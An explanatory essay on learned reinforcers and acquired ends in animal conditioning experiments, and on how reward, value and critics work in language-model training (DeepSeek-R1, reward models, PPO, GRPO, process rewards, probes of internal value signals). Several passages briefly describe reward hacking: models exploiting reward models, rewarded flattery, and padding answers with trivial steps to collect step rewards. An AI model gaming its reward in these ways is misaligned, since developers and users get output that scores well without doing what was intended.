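Each of these methods can fail. Good drivers rarely skid, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover from a skid, and a program trained on them may have nothing to imitate when its car starts to slide. A simulator can make ice too easy to drive on, and the car will then discover the error by skidding on a real road. If the simulator makes ice too dangerous instead, the car will avoid icy roads that it could have driven safely, so it will never discover the error.

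## When does a learned reinforcer become an end in itself?

Solomon's dogs kept jumping over the barrier long after the shocks had stopped, but this doesn't show that they had come to value the jump for itself. They never stayed long enough to find out that they no longer needed to jump, so they may still have been jumping to avoid shocks. To learn why an animal pursues something, an experimenter has to change what that thing leads to and make sure the animal knows about the change.

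A means stops being attractive when the end it serves loses its value, like a train ticket for a cancelled trip. An acquired end is something that a person or an animal first valued for what it led to and now pursues for itself. Someone who began saving to buy a house may still be saving at eighty, with the house paid off and nothing else they want to buy. Rigoli distinguishes the two by the reward function, which assigns a nonzero reward to an end and zero to a mere means, however useful the means is.

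### The devaluation test

Suppose a rat has learned that a light comes before food, and now gets a lever that turns on only the light. The rat could work out that pressing the lever brings the light and the light brings food. Psychologists call this model-based reasoning. Or, like the critic, the rat could rely on a value for the light that it stored during training, called a cached value.

Normally both methods give the same answer. If the food has a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the light is worth 1 and the press is worth 0.9. The experimenter then makes the food bad while the light is off, for example by making the rat sick after it eats some. If the food now has a reward of −1, a rat that thinks ahead values the press at $0.9 \times (-1) = -0.9$ and should leave the lever alone. But the light's cached value is still 1, because the rat hasn't seen the light since the food went bad.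 A rat that relies on the cached value gets a TD error of 0.9 from its first press, just as it would have before.

The test works only if the rat has learned that the food has lost its value, and the well-fed rats described earlier had not learned this. Using sickness to devalue the food avoids this problem, because the experimenter can check that the rat now refuses it.

### Working for a cue after its food has gone bad

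Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues ran this test on a secondary reinforcer in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement* (2005). Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. They then got the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. They still pressed a lever they were later given that produced only the cue. Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself.

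*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reported the same result in eleven rats. The rats first learned that a cue came before flavoured sugar pellets. One group then got the pellets followed by injections of lithium chloride until they stopped eating them. The other group got the pellets and the injections on different days, so they still liked the pellets. All the rats were then given a lever and a chain, one of which produced the food cue for one second while the other produced a control cue. The rats worked more for the food cue, with no measurable difference between the two groups. With so few rats, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but another twelve rats showed the same pattern.

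Burke and colleagues also created a cue that should have had no cached value of its own. They first taught five rats that one light came before, say, banana pellets and another before grape pellets, which they liked just as much. They then added a new sound to each light and gave banana pellets after both. The sound added to the banana light predicted nothing new, so the rats learned little about it, as in other blocking experiments. The sound added to the grape light signalled a change in the food's flavour but not in how good it would be.

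The rats worked about as much for this flavour sound as for the fully trained light. In a related experiment from the same laboratory, rats stopped working for such a sound altogether once the food had lost its value. So a cue can reinforce behaviour purely as a means to a reward, but it can also keep reinforcing behaviour after the reward has lost its value.

These results don't show that a cue has become an end in Rigoli's sense. An actor–critic agent whose reward function contains only food would behave like Parkinson's rats, because its critic would still hold the cue's old value, which is an outdated forecast of food. Rigoli considers the objection that a cached value can't, by definition, be part of the reward function, and calls it too strict. In his view, an animal that chooses a cue regardless of what it leads to is treating the cue as an end. The disagreement is partly about words,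 but it also matters in practice, because the cue's value should fade once the animal sees that the cue no longer leads to anything if that value is a forecast, but not if the cue is an end.

### A cue that is a means and an end at once

Robert Rescorla extended the test to a cue one step further from the food. Rigoli describes how Rescorla's animals first learned that a visual cue came before food and then, in a second stage without food, that a tone came before the visual cue. Rescorla then devalued the food by letting the animals eat their fill or by making them sick. They stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone.

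The likely reason is that only the visual cue, never food, followed the tone, and that cue still excited the animals at the time. They seem to have linked the tone directly to this excitement. To recognize that the tone no longer signaled anything good, they would have had to combine two separate memories, and evidently they didn't. Similarly, rats that learn to fear one cue because of a shock, and then a second cue because of the first, still fear the second after the experimenter has extinguished their fear of the first.

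Rescorla's experiment with the visual cue measured something different from Parkinson's, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other. Both cues came directly before food, but Parkinson's rats still worked for theirs after the food had gone bad. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* sets out Konorski's distinction between learned responses that prepare for a particular outcome, such as salivating or chewing when food is due, and more general ones, such as approaching a cue for something good. A rat has no reason to prepare for a meal it finds disgusting, but the cue may still attract it.

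Rigoli concludes that the first cue is both a means and an end. As a rough illustration, suppose its pull is the average of its cached value and the value the rat calculates from what it knows. While the food is good, both values are 1, so the pull is 1. If the food becomes worthless, the calculated value drops to 0 but the cached value stays at 1, so the pull falls to 0.5. Rescorla measured a response that depended on the calculated value, while Parkinson measured lever pressing, which the cached value could sustain. The tone has only a cached value, so devaluing the food doesn't affect its pull.

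Rescorla measured how animals responded to the tone, not whether they would work for it. According to Rigoli, nobody has tested whether a second cue of this kind still reinforces lever pressing after the food has lost its value.

It is also unclear whether longer training turns a means into an end. Rats trained briefly to press a lever for food usually stop when the food loses its value, but rats trained for longer often continue. Rigoli suggests the same may be true of working for a cue. The closest evidence doesn't support this, though it concerns responses to a cue rather than work for one. Holland found that rats' responses to a food cue still depended on the food's value after extended training.

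### A cue linked to food only by inference

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested whether an animal will work for a cue merely because it can infer that food may follow. They first played 22 rats pairs of sounds that meant nothing to them yet, such as a clicker followed by a siren and white noise followed by a tone. They then followed the siren with sugar pellets and the tone with nothing.

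The rats had made the connection. They later spent more time at the food port when they heard the clicker than when they heard the noise. But they pressed a lever no more for the clicker than for the noise, although they readily pressed for the siren.

Another 15 rats had the same training in the opposite order. They learned about the siren and the pellets first, and then heard the clicker before the siren. These rats pressed for the clicker about as much as for the siren.

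TD learning explains the difference. In the first experiment, the siren had no value when it followed the clicker, so the error was $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$ and the clicker gained no value. In the second, the siren already had value, so the clicker could gain some from it, as Pavlov's black square did from the metronome.

But the flavour sound in Burke's experiment also seems to have had no cached value, and rats worked for it. If knowing what a cue leads to is enough to make it reinforcing, the clicker should have worked too. Sharpe and colleagues speculate that the clicker failed because it never came directly before anything that had value at the time, whereas food had directly followed the flavour sound. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it.

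The evidence that rats worked for the clicker in the second experiment is also weaker than it seems. A peer reviewer of *Preconditioned cues have no value* objected to an analysis that pooled the clicker with the siren and compared them with the two control sounds. A strong preference for the siren could make up for a weak one for the clicker. The published paper gives a separate comparison for the first group's visits to the food port, but it still relies on the pooled analysis for the second group's lever presses.

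| How the cue relates to food | Do rats work for it? | What happens when the food goes bad |
|---|---|---|
| Comes directly before food | Yes | They still work for it, but stop preparing for food |
| Tells them only the flavour | Yes | They stop working for it |
| Comes before a cue that already predicts food | Yes | They still respond to it, but nobody has tested whether they work for it |
| Came before a cue that predicted food only later | No | They stop going to the food port when they hear it |

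### Does an acquired end survive extinction?

Animals gradually stop working for a cue that no longer comes with food, a process called extinction. We would expect this if they valued the cue as a forecast of food, and it is the best reason to doubt that the cue has entered the reward function.

Rigoli replies that extinction may hide a cue's value rather than remove it. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one cage may respond again in another, which psychologists usually call renewal. The response can also return after some time in the same cage, which they call spontaneous recovery. This may be one reason some people's fears come back long after the danger has passed.

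These findings come from classical conditioning, and Rigoli says it is still an open question whether a cue's power to reinforce behaviour returns in the same way. Even if it does, that wouldn't make the cue an end in itself, because the animal may have learned only that the cue no longer leads to food in this cage, or at this time, while still expecting food elsewhere or at other times.

Human values seem to last much longer. Rigoli cites a large body of research suggesting that people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them as adults. He sees this as a hint that acquired ends form early and resist change. But a person who values honesty usually lives among people who approve of it, so the value may never go through anything like extinction. A better test would be to follow people who move somewhere their old values bring them no approval.

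### Rats that chase the sign

Some animals treat a cue almost as if it were the reward. In one common procedure, which the review *The amygdala* calls autoshaping, a light and a lever signal that food will arrive at another spot. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the food. Some rats go to where the food will appear (goal-tracking), while others approach the lever and often sniff or gnaw it (sign-tracking).

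*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) used the devaluation test and found that only goal-tracking depends on the value of the food. The review *The role of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis* likewise describes sign-tracking as often less sensitive to changes in that value. This agrees with Konorski's distinction, because going to the food dish prepares for a particular meal, while approaching the lever reflects a more general attraction.

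Sign-trackers don't overvalue every cue. In an experiment whose results appear in a *Correction (2014)* to the original paper, a lever and a tone together signalled food, and rats could later poke their noses into a hole to get one or the other. Sign-trackers worked harder than goal-trackers for the lever, but not for the tone. A rat can approach and touch a lever but not a tone, so whether a cue becomes attractive in itself seems to depend on both the kind of cue and the animal.

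### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, from liking, the pleasure of getting the reward. The two usually occur together, but not always. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and researchers use these expressions as signs of pleasure and disgust. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum seem to like sugar without wanting it, since they still make the same faces but won't seek out food and would starve if nobody fed them.

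Addiction may be the opposite case. According to Berridge and Terry Robinson's incentive-sensitisation theory, repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system overreact to a drug and its cues, even if the person's enjoyment of the drug stays the same or falls. In line with this, Rigoli cites experiments in which drugs that raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens made animals work harder for conditioned reinforcers. Burke and colleagues note that relapse after treatment often involves exposure to cues associated with the drug.

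A drug user whose pleasure has faded resembles a rat whose food has gone bad, because in both cases the cue still attracts even though the outcome has become worse. This does not make the drug or its cue one of the person's ends in the ordinary sense, since a person can feel a strong urge for something without thinking it worth pursuing. Many people with an addiction sincerely want to stop, and some use the drug mainly as a means of ending withdrawal.

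### Why would evolution produce acquired ends?

An animal that pursued money, warning lights or praise for their own sake would sometimes waste effort. Rigoli argues that acquired ends make up for this by reducing computation. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn and wants to plan six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. There are $30^6$, or 729 million, possible sequences. If the player instead aims for a good position three moves away and plans the rest after reaching it, two searches of $30^3$ sequences are enough, for a total of 54,000. According to Rigoli, money may work like that intermediate position. Because it leads to good things in most situations, a person can seek it without working out each time what it will buy.

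This explains well why animals store values, but not why they would treat a cue as an end. A chess program can score a position and search no further, but the score is still only a prediction of winning, and the program can correct it if it turns out to be wrong. To justify a true acquired end, the argument would have to show that it is better not to make such corrections, or that they take the brain too much effort. Rigoli's partial answer is that ignoring context makes the problem simpler. A person who never asks whether money is still useful has less to think about, but may keep saving it after it stops being useful, like the saver of eighty.

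### Taking over other people's aims

People may also acquire ends by copying other people's, which Rigoli calls imitative incentive learning. A person infers what someone else is pursuing and starts to pursue it too, even though the new aim was never paired with an innate reward. This is plausible, since children adopt many of the interests of the people around them, but most examples have a simpler explanation, so it is hard to prove.

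In an experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children watched an adult attack a doll. Nobody rewarded or punished the adult. Later, these children were more aggressive towards the doll than children who hadn't watched. They may have adopted the adult's aim of hurting the doll, as Rigoli suggests. But they may also have copied the movements, or learned that hitting the doll was allowed.

In other experiments, people who made decisions about money for someone else, and learned that person's preferences from feedback, later shifted their own choices in the same direction. Rigoli points out that the feedback may have acted as approval, which would make this ordinary reinforcement. In a study without feedback, people watched someone choose between two pictures that could each win money, and then tended to favour the picture that person had chosen. They may have inferred that it was more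 likely to pay. A study of "goal contagion", in which people read about someone trying to earn money, counts slightly against Rigoli's idea, because only the readers who already cared about money tried harder to get it afterwards.

Rigoli finds the best evidence in an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children small plastic discs for correct answers didn't improve their performance. The children then saw other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children had done to get them. Afterwards the discs did improve their performance. Since the discs had never come with any other reward, Rigoli concludes that they had become an end in themselves.

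That conclusion goes too far. A child who sees adults handing out discs could reasonably suspect that the discs can be exchanged for something, like the chips in Wolfe's laboratory, or that getting one is a sign of approval. To rule out these possibilities, the experimenters could have shown the children that the discs couldn't be exchanged for anything and that nobody cared who had them. If the children had still worked for the discs, the case for an acquired end would be much stronger.

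A 1976 experiment on learning by watching others get rewards has a similar gap. Children saw other children receive a visual cue followed by a reward, and later did more than a control group to get the cue alone. The experimenters did not devalue the reward, so the children may still have sought the cue as a means to it.

None of these experiments involves an end as abstract as fairness. Rigoli suggests that people may generalise from concrete ends to abstract ones. Someone who has learned to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to parents might infer that their underlying value is respect for tradition, and then apply that value to new situations. He calls this speculative. *Cultural Incentive Learning*, which he wrote with J. Lennon, applies his account of acquired incentives to whole cultures, but it can't be more secure than the laboratory evidence for the learning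 processes it relies on.

### What counts as reward for a person?

If people can acquire ends such as truth or fairness, is achieving them a reward in the technical sense? The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx describes two views in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). Nativists say that reward consists only of innate signals from primary reinforcers such as rich food, sex and bodily harm. On the goal-based view, achieving an acquired goal can also be a reward, for example when someone's children flourish.

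He thinks the dispute arises because people expect reward to be both a simple signal that a brain can learn from and what the person is ultimately trying to obtain. Innate signals suit the first role, and goals such as fairness suit the second.

His main objection to nativism is that it turns science and love into mere ways of getting more food, sex and safety. A nativist can reply that the list of innate rewards may include curiosity and companionship, for which the evidence is fairly good. A nativist can also point to Parkinson's rats, which worked for the cue when they no longer wanted the food, so a learned value can move an animal that isn't after the original reward. A scientist could likewise care about a proof without expecting anything else from it, even if the scientist first learned to care through innate rewards. This answers the charge that all such motives are secretly about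 food, but it leaves open whether the scientist should go on caring once the proof no longer leads to any innate reward.

De Font-Reaulx also objects that if reward is only a signal, the best possible life would be pressing a button that produces it. But people usually regard such behaviour, like compulsive scrolling on a phone, as a problem, and can sometimes resist it.

The goal-based view has trouble explaining where new goals come from. Learning a goal seems to require a standard for judging which goals are worth having, and the goals themselves were supposed to provide that standard. Rigoli's account suggests an answer, since pairing with innate rewards could produce the first acquired ends. But then learning fundamentally depends on innate signals, much as nativists say. De Font-Reaulx also points out that sophisticated goals and simple reinforcers play very different roles. Sugar can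 reinforce a newborn's behaviour, but a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, would reward only someone who understood it, and at most once.

His own proposal is that reward signals are evidence of how good something is, rather than what people are trying to obtain. He compares them to vision. Light on the retina helps a person judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, he thinks the pleasure of eating a doughnut is evidence of what he calls its basic value. Other evidence can also count. Someone who wants the doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without tasting it again.

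The doughnut example doesn't distinguish his view from nativism. A nativist can say that the person foresees the calories leading to weight gain and ill health, and so values the doughnut less. The same kind of model-based calculation makes rats give up a flavour cue when the food associated with it goes bad.

He also shows that TD learning can still work under his proposal. Given the usual technical assumptions, learned values approach the correct ones if the reward signal is accurate on average about basic value, but not if it is systematically misleading. In his example, healthy eating has basic value and sweetness is the signal, so the learner ends up overvaluing sugar.

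The signal can be misleading only if there is a correct value for it to differ from. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that controls how strongly a person is motivated, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes judgements about it accurate. It is then unclear why the lover of sugar is mistaken and doesn't simply value sugar. A critic could say that the proposal moves the puzzle from reward to basic value without solving it. Its main advantage is that it explains why people can think of a pleasure as deceptive, which is hard to explain if pleasure is all they want.

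### Is there a deep line between means and ends?

The experiments are also relevant to the more radical hypothesis that the brain makes no basic distinction between instrumental and final preferences. On this hypothesis, an idea that has often led to good results comes to seem good in itself, and the brain keeps no record of why. Someone who used to open the fridge to look for food may now open it when they aren't hungry and don't know what they are looking for.

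Much of the evidence fits this account. Parkinson's cue was useful only because it led to sugar water, yet rats kept working for the cue when they no longer wanted the sugar water. Evidently they had stored the cue's value without storing the fact that it depended on the sugar water. Burke's rats also worked about equally hard for the fully trained light and for the flavour sound, so an observer couldn't have told from their behaviour which cue was only a means.

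But the devaluation test did separate such cues, and so does brain damage. Burke and colleagues report that healthy rats worked for both a fully trained cue and a flavour sound, while rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex worked only for the fully trained cue. At least part of the brain therefore handles "this leads to banana pellets" differently from "this is good". A strong version of the hypothesis, that every preference works the same way, is false for rats.

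A weaker version of the claim survives, in which an animal can store a high value for something that was only ever a means and pursue it as if it were an end until experience corrects the value. These experiments distinguish values the animal works out from values it has stored, which isn't quite the distinction between means and ends. Primary reinforcers don't depend on later rewards to keep their value. A hungry rat still likes sugar when nothing good follows it, but eventually loses interest in a light that no longer comes before sugar.

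## What plays the part of reward and value in language models?

A language model has no innate rewards, so its developers have to supply them. They don't use any in pretraining, the first stage. A program runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts the model to make the actual next token (a word or part of a word) more probable. Developers then often fine-tune the model in the same way on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. They use reward only in reinforcement learning, when the model writes its own answers and a program scores them.

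*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents these stages for R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason in writing before it answers. DeepSeek first built a simpler version, R1-Zero, by starting reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. The reward came from fixed rules. A maths answer earned 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 otherwise, and a similar rule scored the model's programs on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

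R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in more stages.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, one token at a time | None |
| First fine-tuning | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | None |
| First reinforcement learning | Its own answers to reasoning problems | Rules that check the answer, the format and the language |
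| Second fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples | None, though DeepSeek kept only correct answers for the reasoning examples |
| Second reinforcement learning | Its own answers to all kinds of request | Rules for reasoning, learned reward models for everything else |

When DeepSeek-R1 was trained, its scores improved most on whatever the reward measured (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The first round of reinforcement learning raised its AIME math score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but a score for how often a judge prefers the model's answers rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%. In the second round, the AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, while the preference score rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

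The rule about language rewarded the model for the share of its words that were in the right language. DeepSeek added it to make answers clearer for readers, even though it made the model slightly worse at solving problems. Training therefore directly rewarded the use of one language, which the developers wanted as a means to clarity.

### A learned reward is still a reward

No rule can tell which of two poems about a goldfish is better. For requests like this, developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer a judge would prefer. In the usual design, it gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is

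$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the judges' choices. The reward model can then score answers that no judge has seen.

A language model can judge answers in place of people. To train a reward model for R1's helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the two answers in random order. DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score. It trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

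A reward model's score is a primary reinforcer for the language model it trains, because the score is the reward itself and doesn't stand for another reward that arrives later. This is true even though the reward model had to be trained first. Pain is likewise a primary reinforcer for a child, although evolution took millions of years to shape the pain system.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto that makes the same distinction, treating rewards as primary reinforcers and value functions as the source of secondary ones. Lambert also warns that "value" can mean either an estimate of future reward or a moral principle in this field, and that papers don't always separate the two. A "value model" is a critic, which estimates future reward and has nothing to do with ethics.

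A reward model's mistakes are also harder to correct than a critic's. A critic that overrates an unfinished answer gets a negative error when the reward arrives. If a reward model overrates flattery, nothing later in training corrects the language model for flattering. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), such rewards were feasible at this point only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

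### The critic in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method for this kind of training, is an actor–critic method. The language model is the actor. Its situation is the request plus everything it has written so far, and its action is the next token. The critic is a second network that estimates, for each unfinished answer, how much reward the finished one will earn. If a correct answer earns 1 and $\gamma$ is 1, this value is the probability that the model will get the answer right. Developers need a $\gamma$ very close to 1, because at 0.99 per token a guaranteed success a thousand tokens away would have a value of only 0.00004.

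Suppose the critic gives a maths problem a value of 0.5. The model picks a good method, and the value rises to 0.8. It then makes a sign error, the value drops to 0.1, and the final answer is wrong.

| Step | TD error |
|---|---|
| Picks a good method | $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$ |
| Makes a sign error | $0.1 - 0.8 = -0.7$ |
| Gives a wrong answer | $0 - 0.1 = -0.1$ |

The good method gets some credit even though the answer was wrong, and the sign error gets most of the blame. A promising partial answer therefore works as a secondary reinforcer, much like capturing a piece in chess.

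This example uses the TD error of each step alone ($\lambda = 0$). If $\lambda$ is 1, each step also gets all the later errors, so the good method gets $0.3 - 0.7 - 0.1 = -0.5$. Developers can choose any setting in between. Each setting gives an estimate of the action's advantage, which *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the action's Q-value (the total reward to expect after taking it) minus the value of the situation.

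The word "proximal" refers to a limit on how far the model can move in one round of training. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability by more than a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ doesn't improve PPO's objective any further. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the limit for a token that had a probability of 10% is 12%.

The critic takes a lot of memory and computation because it is typically as large as the language model itself (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). It is also hard to train because usually only the last token gets a reward (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025). The critic has to estimate the value of thousands of partial answers from that one reward.

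### Training without a critic

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that drops the critic to save computing power. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and the training program compares the answers with one another. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

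where $G$ is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each correct answer gets $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and each wrong one gets $-1$. Every token in an answer gets the same number. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one with a sign error, all ten steps become less likely. A blunder becomes more likely if it happened to cancel out and the answer was correct.

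The model can still learn which steps are good, because good steps turn up more often in correct answers. Suppose half the answers to a geometry problem begin with a diagram, and 75% of these are correct, compared with 25% of the others. In a large group the mean and the standard deviation are again both about 0.5, so the tokens that begin the diagram get an average of $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-1) = +0.5$.

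Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. DeepSeek used 16 answers per question. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9, while each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is then 0, so in practice a small constant keeps the division from failing, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.

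GRPO still estimates value. The group's mean reward estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, as a critic would before the first token. But this estimate stays the same for the rest of the answer, so an unfinished answer can't reinforce the step that led to it. In this respect GRPO resembles the learner with $\lambda = 1$ in the lever example.

### Scoring single steps

Process reward models also give feedback before the end of an answer, by scoring each step, whereas the reward models described above judge only the whole. Developers can train one on people's judgements of whether each step is correct, or they can have the language model finish the answer many times from the same step. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the step gets a score of 0.75. A process reward model trained on such scores is effectively a critic, because it estimates the chance of success from a given step.

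It matters a lot whether the training program treats the scores for individual steps as reward or as value. Suppose it gives a reward of 0.1 for every step that looks right and 1 for a correct result. A correct answer in five steps gets 1.5, but a wrong one padded with 20 trivial steps gets 2. If the program instead rewards only changes in estimated value, padding adds nothing to the total, because the changes add up to the final reward minus the starting estimate.

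DeepSeek used neither process reward models nor outcome reward models to train R1's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that these models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the procedure. Both concerns are reasonable, but a critic trained on reliable rewards is less vulnerable to reward hacking, because the final result keeps correcting it. The concern about computing power and complexity applies to critics too.

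Rewarding only the result has its own drawback, which is that the result can be hard to judge reliably. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because it is hard to check whether they are correct. What matters in a proof is the steps, so there is no final number to compare with a known solution. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reliable rewards are also hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model used to assign rewards becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

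### Would a critic make reasoning training faster?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks developers will return to value functions. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Patel that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps on a problem and learn nothing until its solution is graded. With a value function, it could learn much sooner. If the value function rates an approach as hopeless after a thousand steps, that rating could immediately count against the choice to try it.

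Patel raised an objection that he attributed to the R1 paper. He said the value of an unfinished answer may be hard to learn, because a model can continue the answer in so many ways and may later go back and fix a wrong idea it started with. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning". He agreed that learning the value might be difficult but expected it to work.

He also conceded that anything a value function can do, "you can do without, just more slowly". The diagram example shows roughly how much more slowly. Suppose starting with a diagram raises the chance of success only from 49% to 51%. Under GRPO, the tokens that begin the diagram then get about +1 or −1 from each answer, but only +0.02 on average. It takes about 2,500 answers with a diagram for the typical random error in that average to shrink to 0.02. A perfect critic's estimate of the value would rise from 0.50 to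 0.51 as soon as the model drew the diagram.

But a critic starts out imperfect and has to learn from the same final results as GRPO does. It can save time only if it generalises, applying what it has learned about diagrams in other problems to this one. Sutskever himself considers poor generalisation the more fundamental weakness of current models, and a critic built from the same kind of network could share it.

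R1-Zero's results show that training can succeed without a critic if developers have enough computing power to generate many answers. Its 10,400 training steps used 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* concludes that GRPO can match PPO's performance with fewer computing resources. However, Lambert notes that GRPO often needs far more answers per question than PPO, because it can only compare each answer with the others. Some of the resources saved by dropping the critic therefore go into generating more text. A fair comparison would give both methods the same total computing resources and tune them equally well.

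There is some evidence that step-by-step estimates are useful once a model is trained. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) had models write four candidates for each paragraph of a solution and kept the one that a small network scored highest. This network read the model's internal activity and estimated how much the paragraph had improved the chance of success. Averaged over three models, accuracy on a set of maths problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% with random selection. The gain was about 2 percentage points for one model and about 8 for each of the other two. The experiment did not involve retraining the models, so it does not show that a critic would speed up training.

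### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever suggested that emotions may act as the critic in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever also thinks teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each move, because they already have a sense of how well they are driving.

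The comparison makes sense for some emotions. Fear of the glowing stove ring predicts pain, as a critic would. But *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* objects that emotions contain more information than a single number and can alert a person to things they have missed. It adds that emotions are also rewards themselves. The pride someone feels after parking well is pleasant, and it also predicts fewer dents.

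The case of the man with brain damage is weak evidence for Sutskever's idea. It suggests that people need emotions to make everyday decisions, but emotions could help without predicting reward, for example by ending a pointless deliberation about socks. Sutskever thinks the human value function is partly hardcoded and sometimes wrong. His examples are addiction and hunger, which guides people badly where food is plentiful.

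### Signs of a critic inside the model

The critic's job ends with training, so the language model that people use is the actor alone. It might still carry some estimate of how well it is doing. Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the best policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how random the choices are. An actor that chooses well therefore has to contain some information about value. But the formula gives only the difference between $Q$ and $V$. Adding 0.3 to the value of the situation and to every Q-value would leave all the choices the same. A model could know which step is best without knowing whether it is likely to succeed. Xu and colleagues present the argument only as motivation and rely on experiments for evidence.

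In an earlier experiment, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for TD errors in Meta's Llama 3 70B as it learned a game from its prompt. Each round had two choices. The first led to one of two places and never earned a reward. The second earned a reward that depended on both choices. The model played 30 rounds in each of 100 separate runs and often found the best strategy. Its connections didn't change during the game, so it learned only from the record of earlier rounds in the prompt.

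Q-learning, a TD method that stores a value for each action in each situation, described the model's choices better than a rule based only on immediate reward. Demircan and colleagues then analyzed the model's activity with sparse autoencoders, networks that translate this activity into a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature about halfway through the model had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learner, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in that error. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model played worse and less like a Q-learner.

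This is better evidence than a correlation alone. As a control, the researchers switched off the feature least correlated with the TD error, and this did not make play less like Q-learning. The control isn't very strict, because switching off a feature that is rarely active would give the same result. A feature that is equally active but unrelated to reward would have been a better comparison.

In a second task, Llama read another learner's moves on a five-by-five grid and predicted what it would do next. Features in the model tracked that learner's values and errors, so even when a TD-like signal concerns reward, the reward may belong to a character in the text. A third task involved no reward. The model saw a sequence of names generated by a random walk through a network, and features again resembled TD errors, this time for predictions of the next name. A TD-like signal can therefore reflect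 learning about what comes next rather than about reward. The dopamine experiments with neutral cues raised a similar problem.

### What can a probe show?

Xu and colleagues looked inside a language model for an estimate of its own success. They used a probe, a small separate network that learns to predict something from a model's internal activity. Before the model wrote any of its answer, the probe estimated whether it would be correct. The probe could do this using fewer than 1% of the numbers in the model's internal state, and the researchers called these numbers "value neurons". A second probe used what they called "dopamine neurons" to estimate how the chance of success changed after each paragraph. The activity of one of these neurons rose sharply when the model found a key step and dipped when the model made a logical error.

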